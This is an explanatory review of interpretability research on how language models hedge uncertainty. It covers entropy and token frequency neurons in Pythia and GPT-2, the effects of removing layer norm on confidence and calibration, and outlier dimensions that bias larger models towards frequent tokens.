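Another way for a model to hedge is to fall back on how common each word is. In Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident the model is, the closer its output is to the overall frequencies of tokens. They then looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from these frequencies. With $f_w$ for the frequency of token $w$ in the training data, the relevant direction in the space of scores is

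$$v_{\text{freq},\,w} = \ln f_w - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_u \ln f_u$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If a neuron adds $c$ times this vector to the scores $s_w$, the probabilities become

$$p_w \propto e^{s_w} f_w^{\,c}$$

If "the" is 1,000 times as frequent as "cat", then $c = 0.1$ doubles the odds of "the" relative to "cat". If nothing else affects the prediction, $c = 1$ gives exactly the frequency distribution.

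To find neurons that work this way, the researchers again ablated neurons by replacing their activations with averages, but then restored the scores' original component along the frequency direction. A neuron counts as a *token frequency neuron* if restoring this component removes much of the ablation's effect on the loss. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons act directly on the scores. The researchers found them in the last layers of Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest ones.

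Neuron 23.417 of Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, which moves the output closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects this bias. The neuron may be related to a small group of neurons in the last two layers of GPT-2 medium that Geva and colleagues saw promoting rare tokens or function words.

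In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons changed the distance between the output and the token frequencies more than token frequency neurons did. The bias of the final layer norm may explain this. When an entropy neuron increases $\sigma$, it shrinks the part of each score that comes from the hidden state but not the part that comes from the bias, so the bias, which favors frequent words, has relatively more influence. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 should therefore push the output towards common words rather than towards a uniform distribution. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the bias had the largest influence in GPT-2 small. The toy model has no bias, so it doesn't show this effect.

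### The same neurons without layer norm

If entropy neurons work through the final layer norm, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this with the versions of GPT-2 in which they had replaced the norm's divisor with a constant. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 medium for neurons with a high ratio of vector length to LogitVar. The same three neurons, 1083, 1108 and 3144, ranked highest in the original model, the version without layer norm, and a copy they had trained further with its norms in place.

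Replacing each neuron's activation with its average on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens increased the original model's loss for all three neurons, most of all for 3144. The effect was weaker in the further trained copy and disappeared in the version without layer norm.

The last result follows from where these neurons write. The decoding matrix removes their output, so they can change the scores only by changing the divisor, which is constant here. But the result also shows that the neurons had no other important route to the output and that the extra training did not give them a new function. Surprisingly, they kept their long output vectors, perhaps because a few hundred training steps were too few for weight decay to shrink them.

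When the researchers ablated all three neurons at once in the original GPT-2 medium, entropy fell by more than 3% while the average loss changed by about 0.1%. So the neurons mostly affect how confident the model is.

Removing layer norm made GPT-2 medium overconfident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which is like going from an even choice among 17 tokens to one among 13. Baroni and colleagues also report the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. If a model gives its top token a probability of 70% and is right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.1. Without layer norm, the error was 0.034. For the original model, they give 0.0019 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020. The estimate lies outside its own interval, so it is probably a misprint for 0.019, which would mean the error rose by a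 factor of 1.8 rather than 18.

The loss of entropy neurons explains only part of this overconfidence. Removing layer norm lowered the entropy by about 12%, but ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered it by just over 3%. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top three in the further trained copy lowered its entropy to that of the version without layer norm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that without normalisation, the attention and MLP blocks receive more variable inputs and may estimate uncertainty less well.

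The results for GPT-2 XL are different. Its entropy was 2.396 in the original model, 2.381 without layer norm and 2.358 in the copy that had the same extra training but kept layer norm. The extra training alone therefore made the model more confident than the training combined with removing layer norm. The calibration error hardly changed, from 0.022 to 0.025. The paper also says that, unlike in the smaller models, ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL increased confidence "rather than decrease" it. But the ablation also increased confidence in GPT-2 medium, where it lowered entropy. Presumably, the ablation raised entropy in GPT-2 XL, and the paper's sentence has the direction reversed.

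### Outlier dimensions and frequent tokens

Katz and Belinkov's other observation, about the outlier weights, relates to a separate study by Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 100-word Wikipedia passages and recorded the final vector from the last layer. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median absolute value is among the top 1% of all values, so it must be extreme on at least half of the passages.

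They then set all outlier dimensions to zero. The table shows how often the models predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens they predicted across all the passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Different tokens | Different tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
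| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

These vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions, and zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions made the predictions less accurate but more varied, because the models predicted frequent tokens less often. With only the outlier dimensions left, Pythia 12B predicted "the" on 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was still right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for random dimensions.

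Macocco and colleagues also asked how a model with these dimensions can predict a rare word. In Pythia 12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 points to the score of "the" even when the model predicts "States", but the other dimensions outweigh this by adding more to the score of "States". The outliers therefore act like a constant bias towards common words, and the other dimensions adjust for the context.

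If this is right, replacing the outlier dimensions with their averages should do much less damage than setting them to zero. The paper doesn't report this test, but it does find that part of the constant comes from fixed parameters. In Pythia 12B, 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in the final norm's bias and 16 of the 52 in its gain are in outlier dimensions. This fits the role of the final bias in GPT-2. The strongest output directions of the last MLP also tend to have large entries in outlier dimensions.

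The other three models don't fit the pattern. In OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, and removing these dimensions has little effect. Removing them from Stable LM 12B does a lot of damage but makes the predictions less varied. So outlier dimensions can do something else in some models. The study doesn't include GPT-2.

Some older work on rogue dimensions also conflicts with this account. Macocco and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Puccetti and others in which BERT, a model that fills in missing words, seemed to predict frequent tokens *more* often without its outlier dimensions. They think the different kind of model and a different definition of outliers may explain the discrepancy. They also distinguish outlier dimensions from *massive activations*, even larger values that occur only at particular tokens, mostly in the middle layers.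 Massive activations are linked to attention sinks such as the first token.

### Are these the same neurons?

Stolfo and colleagues credit Katz and Belinkov with first observing what Stolfo's paper calls "entropy neurons", and Baroni and colleagues also cite VISIT for them. Belinkov co-wrote both VISIT and the Stolfo paper, which is some reason to trust the identification. But neither later paper reports checking that the neurons are the same, and the criteria are different.

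| | Selected by | Where | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization neurons | High activation on most prompts | Layers 18–23 of GPT-2 medium | No ablation |
| Entropy neurons | Long output vector, low LogitVar | Last layer | Average activation, with and without a fixed divisor |
| Token frequency neurons | Effect through the frequency direction | Last layer | Average activation, with that direction restored |
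| Outlier dimensions | Extreme median value | Coordinates of the final vector | Setting them to zero |

The strongest case for a match is in layer 23 of GPT-2 medium, which both kinds of search cover. A neuron there with a long output vector and a nearly flat projection fits the criteria of Stolfo and colleagues' method, even if it is highly active on nearly every prompt. Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small still had an activation of about 4 when its main trigger was missing, so an entropy neuron could be among the most active on every input while its activation rises and falls with the model's confidence.

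The explanation doesn't carry over easily to layers 18 to 22. A long vector written in layer 19 passes through the norms of all later blocks before the final norm, and each time it shrinks the rest of the hidden state. Later attention heads or MLPs may also read the directions that the decoding matrix ignores. A neuron in layer 19 could therefore affect which words GPT-2 predicts, even if its own projection is flat. Stolfo and colleagues limited their study to the last layer to exclude such interactions.

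Outlier dimensions in the newer models raise the scores of common words, which fits Katz and Belinkov's idea of a bias and the function words in their projections. Entropy neurons, by contrast, work because the decoding matrix barely responds to them, so the same neuron can't mainly do both through the same coordinates. But Katz and Belinkov's outliers are coordinates of the residual stream before the final norm, while Macocco and colleagues look at the vector that the decoding matrix multiplies, after the norm's gain and bias. If the final norm has a tiny gain at the three coordinates from layer 19, those coordinates would lengthen the hidden state without directly affecting the scores, like the last two coordinates in the toy model. One could check this by reading the three gains from GPT-2's published weights.

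Macocco and colleagues leave open whether their outlier dimensions and the token frequency neurons are parts of one mechanism. That seems plausible for some models, since a neuron could promote common words by writing to outlier dimensions. But the outlier dimensions supply a roughly constant preference for common words, while token frequency neurons adjust this preference depending on the input. Neuron 23.417 counteracts this preference by lowering the scores of common words.

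Some of the regularization neurons in layer 23 are probably entropy neurons, but there is no good evidence that some of those in the other five layers are too. Two ablations would help show what a regularization neuron does. If it supplies a constant, setting its activation to zero should make GPT-2's predictions worse, but replacing the activation with its average should not. If it controls confidence depending on the input, using the average should change the entropy of the output much more than the ranking of the words. For a neuron in the last layer, this effect should disappear when the final norm's divisor is held fixed.
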